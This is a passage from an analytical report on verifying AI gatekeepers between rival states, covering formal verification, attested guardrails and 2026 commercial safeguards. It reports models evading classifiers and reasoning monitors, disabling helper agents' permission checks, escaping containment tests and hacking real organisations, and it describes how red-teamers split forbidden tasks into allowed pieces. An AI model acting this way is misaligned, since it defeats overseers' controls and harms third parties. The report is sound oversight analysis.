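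A larger margin helps against weak brakes but not against the wire, since the other computer could ignore a 100-metre limit just as easily. The track test wouldn't reveal the wire either if nobody used it during the visit. Somebody has to open the vehicle and trace the cables to the throttle, which is tedious but possible on a single vehicle.

### HACMS: verified software around unverified software

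On a modern vehicle, the second path to the throttle is often the internal network rather than an extra wire. A typical car contains 30 to 100 small computers, and in 2010 two security researchers showed that the networks linking them were connected, so every computer could send messages to every other. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) uses cars to illustrate this exposure and reports on High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA tried to close such paths with proofs.

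The programme's air team worked on a small quadcopter with open-source software and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots. At the start, a *red team* of professional security testers had six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The testers found serious weaknesses in all the vehicles and could take control of the quadcopter from its operator in flight. The programme then ran in three 18-month phases, and the testers returned at the end of each.

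In the first phase, the air team rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, using languages and tools that made proofs easier. The team proved that the software is free of memory errors, which are behind many break-ins. It also proved that the quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that every valid message that arrives eventually reaches the motor controller. The testers again had full source code and six weeks, this time to disrupt the quadcopter by radio, but they failed.

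The second phase is closer to the gatekeeper problem because the team deliberately left some software unproven. It put an ordinary Linux system with a camera application on the mission computer, next to the verified code. The two were separated by seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and devices. Its developers have proved that its roughly 10,000 lines of code behave as specified, and that no program running on it can gain more authority than a fixed access policy gives it or modify data that the policy puts out of its reach. These proofs cover the translated program that the processor executes as well as the code that people wrote, so for this component they remove the translation gap that Anderson worried about.

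In the quadcopter described in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, one trusted component checked each message, and only that component was connected to the driver for the flight computer's network. seL4 prevented the camera software from creating its own connection. Within the computer running seL4, this comes close to a proof that no message could bypass the check. The check was narrower than an AI gatekeeper's would be, because it covered who had sent a command and not whether the command was wise.

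In this phase the testers started with administrator rights on the Linux system, so they could run anything there. After six weeks they had wrecked the camera application, once during a flight, but had not broken out of Linux or disturbed the flying. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling when the new software ran.

The third phase added a full gatekeeper, a verified monitor that overrides any other behaviour to keep the aircraft inside a defined area. In the final demonstration, malicious software could not push the helicopter out of this area, whether it came from a disloyal maintenance worker or arrived already installed on a camera. In February 2017, the helicopter flew its course during such an attack, and the pilot on board never touched the controls.

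Anderson's objection to tiger teams also applies here, but the proofs had already excluded whole classes of flaws in the verified code, so the testers mostly probed the assumptions around it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* lists finding missed assumptions as one purpose of the test. The proofs and tests are good evidence that a verified layer can contain unverified software, even hostile software, on a machine whose wiring the engineers know.

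Proofs on this scale take a lot of labor. Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, and proving it correct took another 11 and about 480,000 lines of proof. A state that wants a certificate can fund that work, provided the trusted part stays small. Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to verify all code, and think this will probably never be possible.

### What the proofs left out

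HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle, and it excluded radio jamming. These limits made sense for DARPA, which worried about remote attacks because one attacker can carry them out on many vehicles at once.

According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs leave out about 1,200 lines of start-up code and assume that the hardware "works as advertised". A presentation by NICTA (2013), the Australian institute where seL4 originated, lists further limits on the theorem about information leaks between programs. The theorem doesn't cover messages hidden in the timing of events, and it requires engineers to switch off direct memory access, which lets devices read and write memory without going through the processor. The argument that all these theorems together make the whole helicopter secure remained informal.

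Assumptions like these do fail. A tool for stress-testing compilers, which translate source code for the processor, found 325 bugs in various ones, including CompCert, which has a proof of correctness. CompCert's bugs were in a part the proof didn't cover and in its description of the hardware. The tool found none of the kind the proof ruled out, even after six years of processor time.

The exclusions matter more for a rival state than they did for DARPA, because the host owns the vehicles. In the final demonstration, even the disloyal maintenance worker only loaded software and did not add a wire.

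HACMS also gives an idea of how much access an inspection would need. The testers had the source code, the design documents and the vehicles for six weeks at a time, and they worked for the agency that funded the defences. DARPA let all of the programme's researchers work with the quadcopter, whose code is now public, but restricted access to Boeing's helicopter to those with organisational connections to it. A rival's inspectors would presumably get less access than the programme's own researchers did.

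### From physics to probabilities and language

Vehicles have exact equations, but many other environments don't. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, study gatekeepers, which they call *shields*, for systems that learn by trial and error in a world with chance events. Software first calculates, for each action in each situation, the lowest probability of harm that is still achievable afterwards. With a strictness setting δ between 0 and 1, the shield then allows an action if

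> δ × (risk of this action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

At δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the lowest available risk. If the safest action has a risk of 1 per cent, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 2 per cent, but if the safest has a risk of 40 per cent, it allows up to 80 per cent. A safety specification with a fixed upper limit could leave the system with no permitted action in some situations, which is partly why Jansen and colleagues chose a relative limit.

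The shield was tested on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player has to avoid ghosts. In a small maze with one ghost, it raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 per cent. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the system never won with or without the shield, because the shield looked only ten steps ahead and the ghosts could take longer than that to surround the player.

The shield's calculation assumes that every later choice will be the safest one. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of poor choices can still make harm highly likely. That risk is tolerable with a clumsy learner, but a hostile model could pick the worst permitted action each time. Jansen and colleagues also describe a stricter version that assumes the worst later choices, but it may block too much to be useful.

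Researchers have applied similar checks to language-model agents that act by calling software tools. In a small experiment in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), no run with a shield reached the prohibited state, whether or not the experimenters injected malicious instructions. A larger test replaced the language model with a simple, predictable planner to isolate the shield's effect. In that test, the shield added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

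The guarantees such a gate can give depend on the rule. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. A gate can strictly enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, because it only has to add up numbers. It can't enforce a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment without also blocking legitimate payments, because nobody knows when the payment is made whether the confirmation will come. A rule against emailing personal data to strangers is harder for a different reason, which is that a program has to judge whether a text contains personal data and will sometimes be wrong.

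In that last case, Ray shows that one can still derive a statistical bound on missed violations from a sample of past cases. But blocking everything may be the only way to achieve that bound, and it is not guaranteed to hold if an attacker rewords the text to fool the judge. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes a gate for changes that AI agents want to make to cloud systems, likewise describes its assurance as "probabilistic and calibration-dependent". The inspecting state therefore cannot confirm that the certificate is valid just by running a proof checker. It would also have to trust the sample, which the host may have chosen.

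### What a helicopter has that a networked model lacks

An inspector can check mediation on the helicopter mainly because the helicopter has few actuators. A hostile program on board can affect the flight only through the engine and the rotor controls, so the inspector can start from those and trace every connection backwards. A general-purpose model produces text and code, which can have effects through anyone or anything that receives them, so the inspector would have no complete list of actuators to start from. A host could create such a list by connecting the model only to a single piece of equipment, such as the controls of a power grid, but would give up most of the model's value.

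The helicopter is also a single machine that an inspector can open. A mechanic has to install any extra wire, and it is still there at the next inspection. In a data centre, software settings largely determine which computers can exchange messages, and an administrator can change them minutes after the inspectors leave. seL4's theorems also cover only the computer it runs on. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a version of Simplex for many cooperating machines, each with its own local check. It notes that safety then depends on how independent controllers interact, which is substantially harder to reason about.

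Coverage is also less of a problem for vehicles than for AI models. A copied model can run on any suitable chips, but a stolen copy of the Little Bird's flight software is of little use without a Little Bird, and helicopters are large, expensive and fairly easy to count.

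## Attested guardrails: proving that a check ran on a given answer

An inspector who opens a server in a data centre learns very little about which program it is running. Remote attestation addresses this by having the processor report what it has loaded. Cloud companies offer it to customers who rent their computers remotely. In 2026, researchers used it to show the users of an AI agent that a safety check had run on the answer they received.

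### From a loaded program to a signed statement

Suppose a grid operator receives new settings from a distant data centre and wants evidence that a certified gatekeeper, whose source code is public, approved them. Producing that evidence takes four steps, and the operator has to trust someone at each step.

First, the data centre's staff load the gatekeeper into a trusted execution environment, or *enclave*. Even the machine's operating system can't read or modify what runs there, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains in its design for relays between users and language models. The operator can't test this isolation remotely, so it has to trust the processor's designers.

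The hardware then computes a hash, called the *measurement*, of the exact program it has loaded. *Cryptographic attestation*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, lists separate hashes for the whole package, the core of the operating system and the application. An enclave started in debugging mode reports only zeros, so it can't be mistaken for a normal one.

Here the operator trusts whatever does the measuring. At Amazon this is the Nitro hypervisor, which runs the enclaves and records what each one contains. Other computers use a chain of measurements. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the internet engineers' reference architecture for attestation, describes read-only memory that measures the start-up program, which then measures the operating system. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so the operator usually has to rely on someone's assurance about it, typically the manufacturer's.

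In the third step, the gatekeeper checks the proposed settings and requests a signed statement from the hardware. It can include data of its own, and for this purpose it includes a hash of what went in and what came out. If *m* is the measurement, *x* the input and *r* the output, the statement contains

> m and d = Hash(x, r)

with a signature that only the platform's key can produce. The operator trusts the owner of that key to sign nothing false and to keep the key safe. It doesn't have to take *d* on trust, because the public code shows how the gatekeeper computes *d*, and *m* shows that the hardware loaded this code.

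Finally, to check the statement, the operator builds the gatekeeper from the public source code, computes the expected measurement and compares it with *m*. It also recomputes the hash of *x* and *r*, and traces the signature back to the manufacturer's certificate. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds a freshness test, in which the recipient sends a random number beforehand and looks for it in the statement, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as new. All these checks rely on the operator's own checking software, which must also be correct.

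The measurement describes the program at launch. If an attacker later takes over the running gatekeeper through a bug, *m* stays the same and the signatures remain valid. A proof of how the gatekeeper behaves can rule out many such bugs, while attestation establishes which program the machine loaded. Together they partly provide what Ammann asked for, a good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in question.

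### Proof-of-Guardrail

A *guardrail* is a filter on an AI agent's inputs, actions or answers, and users usually have no proof that it ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who offers an agent online and advertises a well-known guardrail. Users can't tell whether the developer left the guardrail out, misconfigured it or weakened it. They can't expect to inspect the agent, because its instructions are a trade secret, and there may be no auditor whom everyone trusts.

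Their solution puts the guardrail inside a public *wrapper*, a program that handles everything the agent receives and sends. The hardware loads and measures the wrapper before the developer adds the private agent, so the measurement covers the guardrail without revealing the agent. In the implementation, the wrapper restricts the enclave's network connections and starts a local relay, which is the agent's only route to a language model. The relay passes requests to a model elsewhere and applies the guardrail to every input, tool call and output. Outsiders can read the wrapper's code to confirm that every access inside this enclave goes through the monitor, as Anderson required.

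Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools, on one machine rented from Amazon. In their demonstration, a user asks the agent on Telegram whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token. The agent advises against it and supplies a signed statement containing its answer.

The researchers also simulated tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 runs, a random byte of the signed statement in 100, and the answer shown to the user in another 100. The user's check detected the change every time. This mainly shows that the researchers put the pieces together correctly, since any sound hash and signature would give the same result. None of the simulated attacks targeted the enclave or tried to break out of the wrapper.

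Running inside the enclave made everything slower:

| Task | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail for unsafe content (Llama Guard 3) | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Writing the answer, same test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Guardrail for factual errors (Loki) | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Writing the answer, same test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

The times varied a lot from one answer to the next, so these percentages are rough. Producing the signed statement took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about five milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, or less than $5 a day, instead of $0.0104 an hour. It was about 18.5 times as expensive mostly because the enclave has to hold an entire small operating system in memory.

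### What a valid attestation leaves open

Jin and colleagues stress that their system does not prove that an answer is safe. Llama Guard recognised only 54 per cent of the unsafe content in their test, so a user could hold a valid attestation for unsafe content that it missed. Because the guardrail is open-source, a malicious developer can also look for such errors deliberately, testing different wordings on a private copy until one gets through.

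A certified gatekeeper would replace the 54 per cent with a proven bound. But publishing the gatekeeper carries a similar risk, because a host could search its own copy for actions that the world model wrongly treats as safe.

The agent is another weak point. It runs in the same enclave as the wrapper, and the measurement doesn't cover it. If a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent execute arbitrary commands, the agent can bypass the guardrail while the attestation stays valid. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only text instructions and no executable code.

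Both of the important AI models in the experiment ran outside the enclave. These were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which wrote the answers, and Llama Guard. The wrapper's code specifies which services it calls, and the wrapper can check that nobody is impersonating them, but the attestation covers only the calls. If the service running Llama Guard had answered "safe" to everything, every statement would still have passed the user's check. This is less of a problem for a gatekeeper built around a proof checker of a few hundred lines, which easily fits in the enclave. *KNOX* (2026) proposes signed statements for each model call and each decision by its monitor. It also proposes one for the policy, so that nobody can later swap in a more permissive policy.

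The Telegram version also leaves the input out of the hash, so its statements show that the agent gave a certain answer behind the guardrail, but not which question it was answering. This matters for an answer like "Yes, that's safe", whose meaning depends on the question.

Even a version without these faults would show only that a particular answer passed the guardrail, whereas the mediation claim is that every answer does. The developer can run the same agent on another machine without the wrapper and give its unsigned answers to anyone who will take them. A customer can notice that her answer came without a statement, but an inspector who never receives the answer can't, and there is no failed check to alert the inspector. GPT-5.1 itself was a commercial service that other customers could use without this guardrail.

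A log can't show that every action was checked. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a hub that approves agents' actions and records each decision in a chain, where every entry depends on the earlier ones. An inspector could then tell whether somebody had altered a past decision, but not whether an agent had bypassed the hub, because an action that never went to the hub leaves no gap in the chain.

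### Tying the weights to an audit

Attestation can cover the model too, if the model runs inside the enclave. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to link a model in service to the one an auditor tested. The developer sends encrypted weights to an enclave, and the auditor sends an encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement in a public log, giving the score and the hashes of the weights and the test. Later, an enclave serving customers loads the model, compares its hash with the logged one and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a statement linking it to the weights, the prompt and the audit score, and the weights stay secret throughout.

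The audit is a finite test, so it has the weakness that Dalrymple criticised. But an enclave could instead run a proof checker on the weights. An inspecting state could then confirm a static proof about a neural network without receiving the network, which would remove a serious obstacle to using such proofs between rivals. The state would still have to trust the maker of the enclave.

In the prototype, a small Llama model, compressed to fit, produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 for a less compressed version on a graphics processor. In the paper's cost table, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics processor, a 48-fold difference. The paper's headline figure of 21.7-fold matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the difference comes from the type of processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead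 of as little as fivefold on graphics processors with their own protected mode.

### Why Apple's users can refuse

Apple has offered a service of this kind since 2024. Its servers, described in *Private Cloud Compute*, handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes measurements of all the servers' software in a log that it can add to but can't secretly edit. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose software measurements are in the log can decrypt it. According to Apple's support pages, the phone withholds the request and alerts the user if it finds an inconsistency in the log. The servers have no remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in and make changes, so Apple's staff can't quietly alter a server while it is running.

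The security firm Trail of Bits called the design excellent, but its *PCC* (2024) also noted that outside review would depend on what code Apple released. Apple promised to publish every production version in executable form, but only part of the source code. Publication can take up to 90 days after a version enters the log. Phones may therefore accept software that no outsider has examined yet, though the log guarantees that Apple can't later hide having listed it. Apple also makes the phone that does the checking.

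The scheme works because the user controls something the server needs. Apple could run a thousand other servers with secret software, and none of them could read her request, because her phone never encrypts anything for them.

A state worried about a rival's model controls nothing comparable, unless it supplies the chips. The host already has the weights, the data and the electricity, so it can run an unattested copy of the model without the inspecting state's permission. The danger lies in that copy's outputs.

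### Recipients that could refuse, and some that could not

The inspecting state may still be able to refuse the system's output. Birkholz and colleagues list this as a standard use of attestation. In their example, equipment in a power grid or a chemical plant accepts commands only from requesters that can show they comply with its policy. A bank could likewise refuse to deal with a system whose state it can't confirm.

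On the grid, attestation is stronger than the plain signature check that substations could otherwise use. The gatekeeper can generate its signing key inside the enclave and have the hardware attest to the public key, so the host has no copy of the private key unless the enclave leaks it. An operator also can't bypass the gatekeeper by reading the model's proposals off a screen and typing them in elsewhere, because the typed settings lack a signature.

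This only works if every recipient rejects anything without a valid attestation. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) sketches a proof that an AI agent can't change a cloud system without a valid certificate, and its first assumption is that the system accepts changes from only one broker. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a proposed standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, requires a strict application to reject any tool server without a valid attestation. A permissive application should report the problem but may connect anyway. If even one substation ran in permissive mode, the AI's output could again bypass the gatekeeper there.

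The substations also belong to the host. The host has good reason to protect its grid from its own model, but a rival can't confirm from abroad how the substations are configured. The rival is much better off when the recipient is on the rival's own territory. Suppose a cable connects the two countries' grids, and the rival's operator accepts schedules only if they carry an attestation. That operator uses its own equipment and checking software, so the rival can know the rule is in force without inspecting the host.

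A recipient in that position could often skip the attestation and run the gatekeeper on its own computer. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that people can require even an inscrutable AI to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. The operator across the border could check such a proof itself, without trusting Amazon's processor or anyone else's. Attestation is more useful when the check involves the host's secrets, such as a detailed model of its grid. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching a short zero-knowledge proof to each action, which would handle secrets without special hardware.

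The target of a cyberattack has no comparable protection. Such an attack is an input that makes a program do something its owner never intended, and the attacker won't attach a gatekeeper's attestation to it. A public website could reject unattested traffic, but it would turn away nearly all its ordinary visitors. The code that reads attestations would also have to accept messages from everyone, which would make it another target. And if a person sends a deceptive email that the model wrote, the recipient sees an ordinary email with no attestation to check.

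Some recipients have no wish to refuse unsigned answers. If the host's own weapons engineers ask the model for a design, they will accept one without a signature, perhaps because the gatekeeper has already rejected the request. A rival would probably worry more about uses like these than about settings for a power grid.

### When the customer is a rival state

In Proof-of-Guardrail, the user deals with two separate organisations, the developer and Amazon. The developer may be dishonest, but it rents the machine from Amazon, which signs the statements and has little reason to lie for one small customer. Jin and colleagues say they trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the keys.

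It's hard to find anyone who could fill Amazon's role between rival states. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* shows the root certificate behind the signatures on these statements, which is valid for 30 years and lists Amazon as the owner and the US as the country. If an American host offered such attestations to China, China would have to trust a company that the American government might be able to pressure, and a false statement signed with the real key would look the same as a true one.

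If the host is China and the processors are American, the US can have more confidence in the signatures, but China would be using a rival's hardware in some of its most sensitive computing. Scher and Thiergart consider hidden back doors in chips a serious concern at this level, and any of the many companies in the supply chain could introduce one. They think it's unclear what would give both sides confidence in the hardware, and that gaining that confidence might take years of collaboration. Relying on a neutral inspector would also be hard, since *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) judges that a third party trusted by all major powers would be extremely difficult to find or create.

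Using more than one manufacturer could help. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each audit on several companies' hardware, so that people can choose later which attestation to believe. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel and Nvidia processors. For components that could leak users' data, Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. All four companies are American, so their independence from each other would not reassure China much. But two states could apply the same idea by running the gatekeeper on one processor from each country and accepting an action only if both had signed it. Neither country's manufacturer could then forge an approval alone.

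Schnabl and colleagues warn that such an arrangement weakens secrecy, because breaking one enclave is enough to leak whatever is inside it. A leak would be serious if the enclave held the model's weights. It would matter less for a gatekeeper, whose code the rival has already seen, although the proposed actions and the world model could still leak. A gatekeeper that only checks proofs also needs little computing power, so it might run on simple processors with open designs. Scher and Thiergart mention these processors as a precedent for trusted hardware but describe them as far slower than the best AI chips.

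That would deal with the manufacturer, but the host would still have physical control of the machine. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the developer had no physical access to Amazon's servers. Apple does control its own servers, and it photographs their components in high resolution, seals each machine with a tamper switch and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the machines arrive at the data centre. A host state would own the building, employ the guards and have as much time as it wanted to try to extract the signing keys from the processors.

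## One model behind several sets of safeguards: commercial AI in 2026

On 1 September 2026, the American developer Anthropic released two products that run on the same weights. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is open only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The accompanying safety document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes them as one model with different safeguards. A fingerprint of the weights would be the same for both, so an inspecting state that checked only the fingerprint couldn't tell which product it had found.

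### What changes while the model stays the same

In Fable, a *probe* screens all traffic for anything related to cybersecurity by reading the model's internal activity. Whatever it flags goes to a *classifier*, a second AI model that Anthropic trained to recognise harmful requests. The two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. When it is, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place on most interfaces.

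The safeguards make a large difference. With them off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working *exploit*, a program that attacks through a software flaw, in 245 of 250 attempts on part of an old version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic doesn't report such scores for Fable because Fable's classifiers fired on every cyber evaluation, which made its results almost the same as Opus 4.8's.

Anthropic relaxes only some of the safeguards for Mythos. At release, vetted life scientists could work without certain biology blocks, and Anthropic planned to relax the cyber blocks for vetted security researchers soon afterwards. Mythos also powers Claude Security, which scans code for flaws, suggests repairs and is available to every enterprise customer. The system card uses the name "Mythos 5.1" sometimes for the version that vetted customers get and sometimes for the model with no safeguards, so the name alone doesn't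 show which safeguards are running.

The checks can also change quickly. Anthropic released the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June, and within two days it had replaced a safeguard against using Claude to develop competing AI models, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026). The first version made Claude less effective at such work and would "not be visible to the user", according to a passage that a reader copied into the Hacker News discussion *System Card*. A customer who got a poor answer couldn't have known whether the safeguard or the model was responsible. The new version passes these requests to an Opus model.

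On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it rates as having "Critical" cyber capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the most advanced features would go only to a small group of testers.

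OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on tasks that asked for a working demonstration of a security flaw, Astra completed 2.4 per cent at the standard access level and 92 per cent at Daybreak Blue, the level for verified defenders. An individual member who hasn't switched on extra account security gets the standard level.

OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a second, stricter limit on what it will help with, and can turn this limit on for accounts it considers risky. This safeguard is in the weights, but it is controlled by an account setting outside them. To predict what Astra would do for a given user, an inspector would need the weights, the classifiers and the settings of that user's account. Any confirmation of the system's identity would have to cover all three and would expire as soon as OpenAI changed a setting.

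### Error rates instead of proofs

None of these safeguards comes with a proof, though the companies do offer measured error rates. Most are trained classifiers, and a proof would first need an exact definition of harmful help, which would have to be far more precise than a usage policy in ordinary language. An inspecting state has no certificate to run through a proof checker, so these products provide no evidence about whether validity can be confirmed.

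SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, sent Astra one set of requests that it thought the safeguards should refuse and another that it considered harmless. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the first set and allowed 95.3 per cent of the second. About one in six requests in the first set got some kind of answer, though some of these may have been of little use to an attacker.

Something as small as a page of instructions also affects error rates. Anthropic tested Fable on harmful requests with its classifiers off. Judged by a deliberately strict standard, 5.3 per cent of the answers helped with the harm when the model had no standing instructions, and 0.5 per cent did when it had the instructions Anthropic uses on its own website.

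Fable's cyber classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's own test set. The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the safeguards, with more than 6,500 requests, and never got a working exploit from Fable alone. In ten sessions, however, its testers split a forbidden task into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a small utility. In four of those sessions they got a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. Still, a certified gatekeeper could have the same problem if it were specified to check outputs one at a time, because no single piece breaks the rule.

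Unlike a runtime proof, a probe depends on the model behind it because it detects patterns inside that model. OpenAI trains and tunes its probes separately for each model. To repeat the tests of a probe, an inspecting state would need access to the model's internal activity, unless an attested enclave ran the tests on its behalf.

Another of Astra's monitors reads the model's written reasoning for signs that it is acting outside its instructions. OpenAI found that Astra controls this reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to. Unlike a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, a proof checker doesn't depend on the model being candid.

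### Five uses of one set of weights

A developer uses the same or closely related weights in at least five settings. The safeguards customers read about mostly concern the first two.

| Use | Safeguards that the developers describe | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Trained refusals, classifiers, account checks; for Astra, also a monitor of its reasoning and actions | Answers and blocks on the outsider's own requests |
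| Restricted customers | Similar layers, with some blocks relaxed | Entry rules and published test scores |
| Internal research | Access controls, encrypted weights, monitoring by staff who can stop a job | The company's own account; some outside tests of its monitors |
| Evaluation | Isolation of the test system, often with the classifiers deliberately off | Whatever the company or the tester publishes |
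| Training | Isolation and monitoring | Announcements of pauses and restarts |

Even the public service has gaps. Astra's monitor works alongside the model, not in front of it, so harm can occur before the monitor pauses a conversation. It doesn't cover one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through another interface, it can raise an alarm but can't pause anything automatically. These may be reasonable choices for a company that wants to catch rare misbehaviour, but they don't meet Anderson's requirement that every access go through the monitor.

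Outsiders learn about internal research and training mainly from what companies choose to disclose. In August, OpenAI said it was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements, which implies that some work had been running without them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company restarted a large training run on 28 August, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold. Published information gave a foreign government no independent way to check either statement.

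A capable model can open a path around the gatekeeper even if the host does not build one. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, starting helper agents with their permission checks switched off, in order to finish tasks users had given it. The rate was below 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, which could still mean hundreds of cases in ten million.

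OpenAI tested this danger more directly by giving Astra 22 challenges based on the kinds of software its internal systems use, including programs that filter what leaves a network. Astra broke through 10 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one. OpenAI notes that its real systems have further layers of containment around such software. Even so, a mediation check that relied on one of these programs would need to be reviewed whenever a stronger model arrived.

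Evaluation creates the most awkward problem for coverage. Testers switch the classifiers off because they can't measure a dangerous ability that a filter hides. Fable's cyber scores would make Anthropic's strongest model look like Opus 4.8. Both companies also make "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual safeguards, and Anthropic uses one as the attacker in its automated tests.

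The claim that no copy runs without the gatekeeper is therefore false at both companies, and for a good reason. A host state that wanted to keep testing its models would have to make a weaker claim, perhaps that it had declared every unguarded copy and confined each one in some other way. Inspectors would then have to check the confinement too.

### When the operator is wrong about the boundary

In July 2026, confinement failed at both companies. OpenAI found that agents in one of its tests had broken into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures.

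The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience with a cyber test that it ran 122 times on seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Almost all of these actions came from Mythos 5, and two came from GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. On the same day, a second testing organisation reported further cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

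AISI had deliberately switched off the classifiers and left the internet connection open. OpenAI says that the agents had permission to attack only the simulated networks, so the boundary was an instruction. AISI misjudged what the agents would do with the connection, whereas in a misconfigured test the operator may be wrong about what the model can reach.

Either mistake would make an honest declaration about mediation false. The developers had full access to their own systems and good reason to avoid such incidents, so an inspector would have learned little from interviewing their staff and finding them sincere. AISI discovered its problem about three days after the behaviour began, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. This suggests an inspecting state would get better evidence from its own monitor on the outgoing connections than from the host's design documents.

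AISI has since begun adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test. It also tested a pre-release version of Astra with the cyber classifiers switched off. AISI found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Outsiders inside the companies

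METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release. It had access for ten business days and could see the model's reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR results from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR said that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it had used one further source it couldn't disclose. AISI has also tested internal safeguards by trying to defeat the monitors that AI companies use on their own systems.

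In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and accept embedded third-party evaluators, who would work inside the companies. What the evaluators can confirm will depend on their access. If they can inspect the production systems, they could compare the weights and classifiers in use with the ones the company described, and repeat the comparison after each change. This would improve on a single visit, since Anthropic replaced a safeguard within two days of a release. They could also trace which interfaces bypass a monitor and look for unexplained jobs in the company's computing logs.

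Coverage would remain the weakest point, because an evaluator at Anthropic can't see a stolen copy of the weights or a copy the company has lawfully supplied to a military site the evaluator can't enter.

A foreign government would have no one inside either company and would receive at most a report. It would have to trust that the evaluators were competent, independent and free to publish. The evaluators would therefore be a root of trust, as open to government pressure as Amazon is in the attestation schemes. Britain's AISI has gained unusual access for a foreign body, but Britain is an ally of the United States, and the companies cooperate voluntarily.

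A rival state would probably struggle to see even what a customer sees. Anthropic has limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations for now, according to tbreak, and OpenAI is restricting Astra's cyber access in what it calls high-risk jurisdictions.

A state doesn't need access to the developer to test a model whose weights are public. AISI and its American counterpart assessed the cyber capability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. They could confirm which weights they were testing, but publication also lets anyone run the model without a gatekeeper.

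Embedded evaluators could still make cheating harder, because a host would have to deceive them, silence them or keep its secret work away from them. If they published on a fixed schedule, a missing report would be a warning to a rival, but the rival would need to know beforehand which sites and computers the reports were supposed to cover.

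## Chips that would refuse to run a model without its gatekeeper

A host state can send embedded evaluators home, but it needs AI chips to run a large model. Some researchers therefore want to build the check into the chips, so that the model won't run unless its gatekeeper runs with it. Remote attestation doesn't achieve this, because the host can still run the same model on a machine that reports nothing.

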